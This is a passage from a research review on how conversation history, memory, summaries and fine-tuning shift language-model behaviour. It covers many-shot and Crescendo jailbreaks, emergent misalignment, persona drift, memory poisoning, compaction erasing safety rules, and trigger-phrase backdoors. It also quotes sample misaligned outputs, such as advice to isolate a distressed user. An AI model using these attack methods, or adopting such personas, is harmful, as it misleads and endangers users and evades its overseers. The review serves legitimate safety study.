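If a model infers what kind of speaker it is supposed to be, bad examples on one subject should affect its replies on others. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment and first observed it in models fine-tuned on narrow bad data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) consider that case fundamentally different from a persona brought out by a prompt.

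In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the version that needs no training. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked it about something else. In one condition, the advice appeared as earlier answers in a question-and-answer pattern for the model to continue. In the other, the same words appeared as excerpts from documents.

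The question-and-answer version raised the rate of misaligned replies by about 30 percentage points for both subjects, while the rate with documents stayed below 1%. The gap remained on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. On these, 28.6% of replies were misaligned when the money advice was presented as earlier answers, compared with 1.1% when it was presented as documents. Asked about feeling isolated after a move abroad, the model given the advice as earlier answers recommended cutting off the person's social support. People who labelled replies without knowing which condition produced them found the same difference.

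Misaligned replies were common only when the model was given harmful documents and told to carry on in their style. Under those conditions, 54.3% of replies were misaligned for each subject. Without the instruction the figure was at most 1.4%, and with harmless documents it was zero with or without the instruction. We would expect this if the model is inferring who is speaking, because a string of bad answers from an assistant reveals much more about who will write the next reply than a document that quotes bad advice. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would also produce this pattern, since a model told to imitate harmful text will write harmful text.

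Their experiments also bear on whether a model's own past replies influence it more than the same words from someone else. They put the eight bad answers either in the assistant's own turns or in the output of a software tool. Without an instruction to continue, neither placement caused much general misbehaviour, with at most 4.8% of replies misaligned. With the instruction, Gemini's rate rose by roughly 45 percentage points in both cases. But xAI's Grok 4.1 gave 35.2% misaligned replies after money advice in its own turns and under 2% after the same advice from a tool. Who the answers are attributed to seems to matter for Grok, at least, although tool output also fits into the conversation differently from an assistant's turn.

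Many models don't show this effect. Liu and colleagues found no gap between answers and documents in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Even on Gemini, an operator message marking the bad advice as untrusted evidence prevented the effect. In four tests, explicit instructions to continue had produced misaligned replies 40% to 56% of the time. With the message added, none of the 105 replies in each test was misaligned.

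### When more examples don't help

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that examples work as evidence in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* They filled the contexts of several Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens and found that total length mattered more than the number of examples. Harmless questions and answers, one exchange repeated hundreds of times, and even meaningless filler text often worked at least as well as harmful examples. As length increased, the success rate typically peaked early, fell, and then recovered near the model's context limit.

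If they are right, refusal training may simply hold less well in a very long context, and part of the many-shot effect is neither escalation nor inference. But their main experiments began by telling the model to play a secret role, and models mostly resisted when the opening instruction was a safe one. The role may already have suggested a compliant speaker, so that the filler only had to weaken the model's resistance. Length alone also can't explain why Anil and colleagues' examples about discrimination failed where a similar number of varied examples succeeded. Kim and colleagues found no such advantage for variety. They suggest the difference may come from the source of the examples, since they used public datasets, while the earlier study had a model write new ones.

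Liu and colleagues report another exception. On Gemini, the money advice had the strongest effect with two to eight examples and a weaker one in longer lists, as the model refused more often. Small open models given 128 examples mostly refused or became incoherent. Longer lists should have worked better if each example were simply more evidence of an obliging speaker. But a long run of reckless answers is also evidence that somebody is staging an attack, and a model trained to recognise such attacks could become more likely to refuse with each example.

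## What changes inside the model as the conversation goes on?

A model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, but its activations differ from turn to turn. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token, and they depend on the token and all the text before it. They can help explain why earlier turns affect the model's reply. The model might process a forbidden reply as harmful and write it anyway, or the earlier turns might lead it to process the same words as harmless.

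### The same reply after more turns

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. One was the original. The other had circuit breakers, a defence that Zou and colleagues published in 2024 and that works on activations instead of wording. Write $h$ for the original model's activations on a harmful reply and $h'$ for those of the copy in training. Training reduces

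$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, at which point the loss is also 0. The model can then no longer continue a harmful reply as it usually would, and it refuses or writes gibberish. A second part of the training keeps the activations for harmless exchanges close to their original values.

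The researchers trained a probe to measure how each version processed a reply, using 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges of one request and one reply each. They recorded 4,096 activations from one layer for every token of every reply, and the probe classified each token as coming from a harmful or a harmless exchange. It was right for at least 99.7% of the tokens it had not seen. The researchers seem to have split the tokens at random, so tokens from the same reply could appear in both the training and the test data, which would make the test easier.

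They then applied the probes to five successful Crescendo dialogues. If $u_i$ is the user's $i$th message and $a_i$ the model's answer, the model read

$$x_k = (u_{n-k+1}, a_{n-k+1}, \dots, u_n, a_n),$$

the last $k$ of the dialogue's $n$ turns, always ending in the same final answer.

In both versions, the probe tended to classify a smaller share of the final answer's tokens as harmful as $k$ rose, usually with the sharpest drop at the first added turn. A dialogue about firearms was the exception, perhaps because it was unlike the harmful examples in the training data. With the whole dialogue included, the answer's activations were closer to those of the harmless examples. When the researchers replaced the dialogue with a direct request for the same thing, the share classified as harmful rose considerably.

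Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model's activations stay in a region where it normally complies because each question in a Crescendo dialogue lacks any explicit sign of harm. In the detective-novel example, a sentence naming the lighthouse keeper as the murderer is plainly a spoiler when it answers "Who did it?", but after three questions about the plot it could be just another detail.

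This would also explain why circuit breakers transferred poorly. They were trained to disrupt the activations associated with harmful replies to single requests. A Crescendo reply produces activations more like those of harmless exchanges, which the training was designed to leave alone. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the protected one. Zou and colleagues had reported an average of 3.8% for unfamiliar single-turn attacks on the protected model. With at most 200 attacks on each version, the ten-point difference has a standard error of about five points, so the defence may not have helped overall. It seemed to help on one of the ten objectives, where the success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1%.

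As reported earlier, putting the whole dialogue into one user message gave nearly the same probe readings. Hiding the model's earlier answers from the final one had mixed effects. In some dialogues the final answer then read as more harmful on the probe, which suggests that the earlier answers had helped make it look harmless. In others the reading hardly changed, and the user's questions may have been the main influence. But if the masking blocked only the direct connection, some information from the earlier answers could still have reached the final one through the user's later messages.

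A low reading doesn't guarantee compliance. When the firearms dialogue was sent as a single message, the model refused, although one refusal could be chance.

The main limitation, apart from the small number of dialogues and models, is that the probes were trained on single exchanges. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have picked up something other than harmfulness that distinguishes those exchanges from a long conversation. A useful control would place the same number of harmless turns on an unrelated subject before the same final answer. If the harmful share fell just as far, the probe would be responding to the conversation's length.

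### A path that was mostly length

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, show how easily length can look like something more interesting. They ran 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four models, of which 69.6% succeeded, and represented each message as a point in a space with up to 4,096 dimensions. A conversation then becomes a path through the points $v_1, \dots, v_N$. Its total length and directness are

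$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \lVert v_{i+1} - v_i \rVert, \qquad \eta \approx \frac{\lVert v_N - v_1 \rVert}{L}.$$

Directness is 1 for a path that goes straight from its first message to its last, and lower for one that wanders. If an attacker has to steer a conversation towards a forbidden subject, measures like these might reveal the steering before any single message looks dangerous.

The classifier's initial accuracy was high because it mostly relied on the length of the attack. Given one successful and one failed attack chosen at random, it ranked the successful one as more likely to succeed about 99% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight turns allowed. Leaving the number of turns out of the classifier's data made no difference, because $L$ grows with every message and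 so still indicates the length.

Ozmen and Majumdar then used only the first six turns of conversations at least that long. The figure fell to between 65% and 70%. It stayed above chance even when the classifier had only the first two turns, which would be early enough for a useful warning.

The remaining signal in the text is modest. The researchers used separate software to convert the messages into points, so the paths don't directly measure the activations of the models under attack. All the conversations were attacks, so the classifier learned to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, not attacks from ordinary conversations. Some goals may have been easier to achieve than others, and some of the four models easier to attack, and either difference could show up in the opening turns. The researchers didn't delete or reorder messages or change the subject, so the experiment can't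 show that the shape of a conversation contributes to its outcome.

### Does the model stay where it was?

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured a model's position turn by turn. This provides a way to look for inertia, a tendency that continues after the conversation has left the subject that caused it.

Researchers had three open models of 27 to 70 billion weights play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. The models answered 240 questions as each character, under five different instructions. The researchers averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the mean across characters from the average for the model's usual persona, the helpful Assistant its developers trained it to present. This gives a direction in activation space called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on the axis shows how close the model is to its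 usual persona, and persona drift is movement away from the Assistant end.

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed in the Assistant's range during coding and writing tasks. They drifted well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI, although the simulated users weren't trying to jailbreak them.

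A steady drift looks like a climb, with each turn starting from where the last one ended. It could equally come from users whose messages become steadily more emotional, with the model responding afresh to each one. Let $s_t$ be the model's position at turn $t$ and $u_t$ the user's latest message. A simple equation covers both possibilities:

$$s_t = \rho\, s_{t-1} + f(u_t) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $f(u_t)$ is the effect of the message, $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation, and $\rho$ measures inertia. If $\rho$ is 0, the previous position has no direct influence on the current one. If $\rho$ is 1, the model stays where it was until a message moves it, and the content of that message should predict the change, $s_t - s_{t-1}$.

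Lu and colleagues didn't estimate $\rho$, but they tested how well the latest message predicts the model's position and the change in position. It accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in the change. We would expect this if $\rho$ is small and successive messages tend to be alike. A model's position seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message, whereas a recruit on Moghaddam's third floor would still be there after an evening of unrelated conversation.

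The result doesn't rule out inertia. The user's message responds to the conversation so far, so it carries some of the history with it. For example, someone who has just received an intimate reply may write something more intimate in return. An experimenter could separate the effect of the message from that of the earlier turns by sending the tenth message alone in a new conversation and checking whether the model ends up in the same position. Lu and colleagues don't report a deletion test like this, and they didn't shuffle the turns.

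One conversation came closer to a neutral-topic test. Its opening message told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of illegal financial information, and the model moved far from the Assistant end and consistently answered unethical questions. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for ordinary explanations brought it back. After enough explanations, its position returned to normal, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs.

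The other half still need explaining. Without a jailbreak, the three models gave harmful replies to between 0.5% and 4.5% of such questions. If the rate for this question was similar, the earlier turns still had a large effect even though the model's position looked normal. The opening instruction to play the broker was still in the context, and that is probably enough to explain the effect. Deleting the instruction and keeping the ordinary explanations would show whether anything else had persisted. Many of those explanations were also about trading, so the subject had not really changed.

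A larger experiment has the same difficulty. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a character and an unrelated question in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the instruction to play the character still applied in the second turn. The particular role also mattered, as the model gave more harmful answers when playing a demon than an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant end.

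*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) leans more towards inertia. The researchers treated conversations as Markov chains, in which the chance of a behaviour depends on what the model did in the previous turn, and measured how consistently behaviours such as hallucination continued. They also measured how similar the model's activations were from one turn to the next. The two measures were strongly correlated across three model families and six datasets, and the paper describes a "geometric trap" that confines the model. The correlation is compatible with a trap, but a run of similar questions would produce it too. A test that kept the conversation history but changed the subject would again distinguish the two explanations.

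### Holding the persona in place

Lu and colleagues also tried to limit drift by changing the activations directly. If $v$ is a vector of length one pointing towards the Assistant end, their method, activation capping, replaces the activations $h$ at certain layers with

$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position on the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $\tau$ is 10. At position 12 the minimum is 0, so the activations don't change. At position 7 it is $-3$, so the method adds $3v$, which moves the activations back to 10 without changing them in any other direction. The researchers set $\tau$ near the typical position of the Assistant's own replies and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

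Capping reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers also replayed several troubling conversations with the cap on, using the same user messages. In one original conversation, Llama had drifted until it encouraged a simulated user in distress who hinted at suicide. With the cap, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

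Capping changed a model's position on the axis and its behaviour changed too, which is evidence that the position affects behaviour. It doesn't show how much the model's past position matters, because it corrects the activations at every token, whether they drifted gradually or shifted with the latest message. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and the researchers turned off written reasoning in the one that offered it, so drift in current commercial models could look different.

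### Beliefs that move with the reading

A model's stated opinions can shift as well as its persona. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked the question again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and doubtful requests, GPT-5 had changed its answer in 54.7% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model used factual arguments to persuade it, GPT-5 changed its answer in 72.7% of cases.

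A long conversation can also move a model towards refusal. For the doubtful requests, Geng and colleagues chose cases that one model would answer and the other would refuse. Claude often kept refusing, which could persuade its partner that the request was harmful.

Reading had a smaller effect. Grok 4, from xAI, changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading texts by or about political figures, usually in the direction of the text. To find out which part of the reading was responsible, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most closely related to each question. Grok's shift after conservative texts stayed between 83% and 90% whether they masked 10 sentences or 200. These figures are higher because the test used a selection of texts and questions. They conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information.

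The masking test deleted only part of each text, so its result is weaker than it looks. The texts were up to 80,000 words long, so removing 200 sentences left thousands in place, many of which could have made the same case in other words. When Grok read only the selected sentences, the shift after conservative texts was between 77% and 90%. In that case the relevant sentences alone were nearly enough, which doesn't fit well with the idea that framing is what matters.

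The before-and-after figures also need a baseline, because some answers would change if a model just answered the same question twice or read something unrelated in between. Geng and colleagues asked the second time right after the discussion or reading. They say future work should find out whether the shifts persist or fade, which is what the neutral-topic test checks.

In conversations of two to ten rounds, most of the change in the models' stated opinions came early, while their choices in practical tasks, where each option implied a position, kept changing for longer. A long sequence of steps may therefore be unnecessary for changing a model's stated opinions, though it may matter more for changing its choices.

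### Recovering from a wrong turn

The clearest evidence that earlier turns can worsen a model's performance comes from harmless tasks. Laban and Hayashi found that models did much worse when they received an instruction piece by piece. Two further conditions in their study show how much of this drop remains once the model has all the pieces together. The table gives average scores, out of 100, for two OpenAI models on four tasks.

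| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces restated | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Listing the pieces together in one message restored nearly all of the performance, but restating them at the end of the conversation restored only about half of what the models had lost. The restated message contained everything the models needed, so the remaining gap, 14 points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o mini, must come mainly from the earlier turns. Comparing the two results amounts to a deletion test, and it shows that the earlier turns interfered even when they were no longer needed. The task stayed the same, so the test doesn't show that the interference would spread to a new subject. Laban and Hayashi advise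 users who are not making progress to gather their requirements into one message and start a new conversation, which removes the earlier turns.

Models score lower when they receive instructions piecemeal than when they receive them whole, and one explanation attributes much of this drop to the models' own premature answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* by replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and having it write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original drop was between 0.14 and 0.22 for the five models, so the replacement recovered only about a seventh of it on average.

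The average effect was small, but the replacement had large effects in both directions. On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, it corrected 51% of the failures and turned 15% of the successes into failures, so some earlier replies evidently contained useful work. Shortening the context didn't cause the effect, because repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original reply gave almost exactly the same result.

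If a model's own replies explain so little of the average loss, the rest may come from spreading the user's information over several messages. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models keep their ability but misjudge what the user wants. They report that a method aimed at this misjudgment recovers much of the lost performance.

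Li and colleagues also replaced the model's replies one at a time, keeping the user's later messages and letting the model rewrite its own later replies. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse when given an instruction in pieces than when given it all at once. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, and often several did. Most replacements changed nothing, and replies near the end were no more important than earlier ones. Not every step in the sequence seems to be needed.

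Chance may account for part of the 64%, because each conversation had about six opportunities to improve. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the strongest replacements twice, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times, even with the temperature at zero. Rerunning the failed conversations with nothing replaced would show how many recover anyway.

In Qwen3-14B, a small open model, replacements that improved the result generally changed the activations at later turns more than replacements that made no difference. Li and colleagues looked for a sign, such as the model's attention to a reply, that would identify the important replies across three kinds of task, but found none. They also restored the original activations late in the conversation to see whether the improvement would disappear, but the result was too uncertain to show that the improvement depended on the changed activations.

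### The tests that are missing

The table compares the studies by the tests they ran, including partial versions.

| Study | Earlier text deleted or replaced | Same content at once, or in another order | Subject changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Yes; the final answer looked more harmful | At once only; little difference | No |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | No | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues | No | No | One conversation; refusals partly returned |
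| Geng and colleagues | Some sentences; no consistent effect | Selected sentences at once; mixed results | No |
| Laban and Hayashi | In effect; performance improved | At once only; performance nearly restored | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes; helped some answers and spoiled others | No | No |

None of these studies shuffled the exchanges of a finished escalation, so the fall in Bullwinkel and colleagues' readings may depend on the escalating order, or the same exchanges may cause it in any order. The studies also didn't switch to a truly unrelated subject after an escalation and compare the model with one that had just had an equally long, harmless conversation.

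An experimenter could run both tests on an open model and record its activations as well as its replies. The first request on the new subject would be the most informative point for inertia. If the activations look normal there but the model still complies more often than usual, as Qwen may have done in the broker conversation, the probe or axis does not capture some effect that the text still has.

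## What remains after the conversation ends?

The reader who learned the murderer's name could open a new chat and ask "Who did it?" The chatbot would be as likely to decline as it was before she first used it, provided the publisher's application stores no memory and nobody has trained the model since.

The model's internal activity doesn't survive on its own. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) asks which part of a language model, if any, could count as a mind, and considers a conversation that moves to another server halfway through. The model on the new server can use the transcript to rebuild things the text doesn't show, such as a rhyme it had chosen before writing the line. This requires the transcript, and a different model might choose another rhyme.

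A step can therefore outlast its conversation only if somebody stores text that a later context will include, or changes the weights.

### Notes for next time

Many assistants now keep a memory of their users. So do agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a calendar or an e-mail account. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process in two lines:

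$$M' = M \cup W(U, M), \qquad y = G(U', R(U', M')).$$

After the user's input $U$, a writer $W$ adds entries to the memory $M$. In a later conversation, $R$ retrieves entries that seem relevant to the new input $U'$, and the model $G$ generates the reply $y$ from $U'$ and those entries. Depending on the product, either the model or a separate program that monitors the conversation selects what to store. In both cases the entries come back as text, so carry-over through memory is still conditioning.

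Pulipaka and colleagues studied false memories that an outsider plants through a document the assistant reads for its user. A false memory has an effect only if the system stores it, retrieves it later and acts on it. In tests with 700 pairs of documents and false memories, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change the assistant's actions. The researchers then tested for effects in new conversations without the document. When a separate program managed the memory, the system stored the false memory, retrieved it and behaved as the attacker wanted in 41% to 74% of the tests of conversational behaviour. Some defences reduced how often systems stored false memories, but they didn't work reliably across models or against attackers who adapted to them.

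*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a memory entry over many later tasks. The researchers gave agents 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, with a fresh context for each task, so earlier tasks could affect later ones only through memory or through changes the agent had made to its files and accounts. The attacker's text appeared once, in the output of one tool. All five memory systems were susceptible, though to very different degrees, and tailoring the text to a particular system raised the success rate by roughly 2% to 31%.

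Yang and colleagues distinguish between persistence, in which the agent keeps retrieving the original entry, and propagation, in which new entries contain the same instruction. Propagation can happen when an agent reads the entry, acts on it, and stores a record of what it did. The researchers left retrieved memories out of the record that each task sent to memory, so the software couldn't spread an entry just by copying it. Propagation resembles a staircase more than anything within a single conversation does, because each session's actions become part of the starting point for the next. It also makes the effect harder to remove, since deleting the original entry leaves the newer ones in place.

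Checking memory entries as the system writes them is not enough. *MemPoison* (2026) found that such checks are much less effective when no single entry is plainly harmful. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the study, the checks admit entries that become harmful only when combined with others or triggered by a later event.

In these experiments, researchers plant an instruction in the model's memory from outside. An escalating dialogue would have to create its own memory entry, which could help or hinder later requests. A note that the reader likes to know how books end might make the model more likely to reveal the next ending, while a note that she tried to get around the spoiler rule might make it less likely. To test this, an experimenter could run an escalation, keep only the memory it produced, and ask a direct question in a new conversation. The control would be the same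 question asked with a memory from an equally long, harmless chat.

### What a summary leaves out

Agents often produce more text than their context can hold. Many systems then use compaction, which *Slipstream* (2026) describes step by step: the agent pauses, a model writes a summary, the summary replaces the original context, and the agent resumes work. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the products that do this. If $S(c)$ is the summary of the context $c$, the next reply is a draw from

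$$p(y \mid S(c), \theta).$$

Only what the summary keeps can affect later replies, and it can do so even after the exchanges that led to it are gone.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that when real sessions between users and coding agents were compacted into summaries, instructions about how to work and what not to do were dropped six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The summaries mostly kept information the agent could have reread from its files, whereas a rule the user mentioned once may exist nowhere else. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary omitted the user's restriction and changed the task to deleting promotional and spam e-mails. The paper proposes extracting such restrictions and storing them separately from the summary.

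*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this loss from a more familiar problem, in which a model gives too little weight to a rule that is still in a long context. A larger context window would delay compaction and so help against deletion, but it could worsen the other problem. An attacker can also try to cause deletion by influencing the summary so that it omits a legitimate safety rule.

A summary of the lighthouse chat might record that the reader is interested in the plot and that the keeper is the murderer. If the publisher's rule against spoilers was in the summarised part but was left out of the summary, the chatbot would still have the murderer's identity but not the reason to withhold it. But a summary could also state openly what the reader's questions had avoided saying. Crescendo's swear-word dialogue almost always failed once the user named the word, so an explicit summary might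 make the model refuse again. One could test which effect is stronger by summarising a successful dialogue and sending the next request with only the summary as context.

### From transcript to weights

Training a model on transcripts can let a conversation affect later replies even when its text is no longer in the input. The effect depends largely on which input the developer pairs with the reply. If the input is the whole lighthouse chat, the model becomes more likely to name the keeper after those particular questions, which it already tended to do. If the input is only a direct request for the ending, the model learns to give the ending away without the earlier questions.

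Training can also change replies to questions that look nothing like the training data. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small specialised data set, using 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, while a copy trained on secure code did not. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the rate of malicious answers was 20% on eight questions the original researchers had picked for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. This is the original form of emergent misalignment, produced by changing the model's weights rather than by putting examples in the context.

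Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that bad advice had the same effect as bad code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, slightly more so if the errors were subtle, while those trained on correct answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

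Real transcripts would contain far fewer bad answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. They warn that these aren't safe limits, because other studies have corrupted models with much smaller shares. Human-written data, which resembles real chat logs more than synthetic advice does, caused broad misalignment only if training also made the model slightly incoherent or the model was already slightly misaligned. These experiments show that training on bad conversations could cause a broad and lasting change, but not that a few jailbroken chats in a large training set would.

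The effect also does not occur in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure or insecure code and had them complete 240 neutral openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code and described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. But only this model and one other, also with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect in each of two training runs.

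The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. That count may be too optimistic, because Schreiber and Goldstein treated a stopping point as safe if the model didn't differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from the copy trained on secure code, and this test could have missed a small difference.

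Emergent misalignment also differs from the effect of a jailbreak. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct harmful requests while answering open-ended questions badly. In the lighthouse chat, by contrast, the chatbot stopped refusing one thing, and nothing suggests that its other answers got worse.

### How easily does it reverse?

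Wang and colleagues used secure code to retrain the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead, a subject unrelated to the original problem, lowered the score to 0.5%.

On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds were still above their original level when the retraining ended. The model retrained on health advice had almost stopped behaving maliciously in general, but it still wrote insecure code, the habit that had caused the malice, more often than the model retrained on secure code. A single measure of recovery can miss part of what remains, as it can with people who leave terrorism.

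*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how quick and complete such recoveries are. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Forty good examples initially seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned during the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers used answers of similar length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. This was one small model, so it doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but a similar check on GPT-4o would be useful.

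Attempts to prevent the change during training have also had mixed results. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised the internal features linked to misbehaviour. The penalty worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment gradually returned as training continued, perhaps because the model found another way to compute the same behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed the relevant directions and reported that misalignment had not returned after a second pass.

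Ordinary tests can also miss a lasting change. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two small models on 500 malicious answers to questions that began with a trigger phrase and 500 good answers to the same questions without it. The models then answered in the malicious character when the trigger was present, but otherwise behaved almost as they had before training. A few neutral questions in a new conversation would not have revealed that the weights had changed.

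### Comparing a prompt with training

A prompt can make a model act maliciously for one conversation, and training can make it do so in all of them. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, allow researchers to measure both changes on the same scale. The researchers ask a model to answer questions while showing a trait, such as sycophancy, and again while suppressing it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, defines the persona vector $v$ as the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Let $h(c, \theta)$ be the average activations while the model writes its reply, $c'$ the context with a prompt added, and $\theta'$ the weights after training. The two shifts are then

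$$\Delta_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{\big(h(c', \theta) - h(c, \theta)\big)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{train}} = \frac{\big(h(c, \theta') - h(c, \theta)\big)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

If the two numbers are equal, the prompt and the training have moved the model equally far towards the trait.

Beckmann and Butlin report that Chen and colleagues' vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted the character changes that narrow fine-tuning produced, and could control them. They point out that, in the simplest case, fine-tuning can learn to add a fixed multiple of a trait's vector $v$ to the activations at every token, which has the same effect as permanently steering the model towards that trait.

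Prompts and training seem to activate some of the same internal features. Wang and colleagues found one in GPT-4o that became more active in all their misaligned models. It also responded strongly to jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona and, in ordinary text, most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to a normal model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with four open models. Steering single features produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62% in normal models and lowered the rates in misaligned models almost to their original levels. A model may therefore have learned its malicious characters from stories long before a prompt or fine-tuning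 brings one out.

Experiments by Su and colleagues show how a lasting change from training can combine with a temporary one from a prompt. Su and colleagues wrote jailbreak prompts to suit a particular character and gave the same prompts to models before and after training on that character's answers. The prompts worked at most 1% of the time on the original models and between 45% and 81% on the trained ones. The experiments changed the weights and kept the text the same, which is the reverse of deleting earlier turns.

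Successful prompts also moved the trained model's activations far along the persona vector for evil, while failed direct requests hardly moved them. Su and colleagues call this evidence correlational. The comparison is also uneven because the successful prompts produced harmful answers and the failed requests did not, and that difference alone would probably change the activations.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

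Mathematically, the line between changing the context and changing the weights is less sharp than it looks. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a context on a model's output can be written as a small change to its weights. Most language models are stacks of blocks, each of which has two parts. An attention layer combines the current token with information from earlier ones, and a small network then processes the result. Let $A(x)$ be the attention layer's output for token $x$ without any earlier text, $A(C, x)$ its output with the context $C$, and $W$ the first set of weights in the network. If $\delta = A(C, x) - A(x)$ is the difference the context makes, define

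$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}.$$

Multiplying out gives

$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(x) + W\delta = W A(C, x).$$

The altered weights therefore produce exactly the same numbers without the context as the original weights do with it. $\Delta W$ is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. It is the smallest change that satisfies the equation.

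Suppose that $W$ is the single number 3 instead of a matrix, and that the context raises the attention output from 2 to 4. The result is $3 \times 4 = 12$. Without the context, a weight of 6 would give the same result, since $6 \times 2 = 12$. For the next token, the context might raise the output from 5 to 6. The result is then $3 \times 6 = 18$, and the weight that gives it without the context is 3.6, since $3.6 \times 5 = 18$. The equivalent change of weights is therefore different for each token.

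The proof requires $A(x)$ to be nonzero. The version above covers one simplified block. The full theorem covers a stack of realistic blocks by also changing some constants that the network adds. Dherin and colleagues checked it on a ten-layer model trained on linear regression, a simple statistical task, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to a wider range of models but leaves the study of models trained on language to future work.

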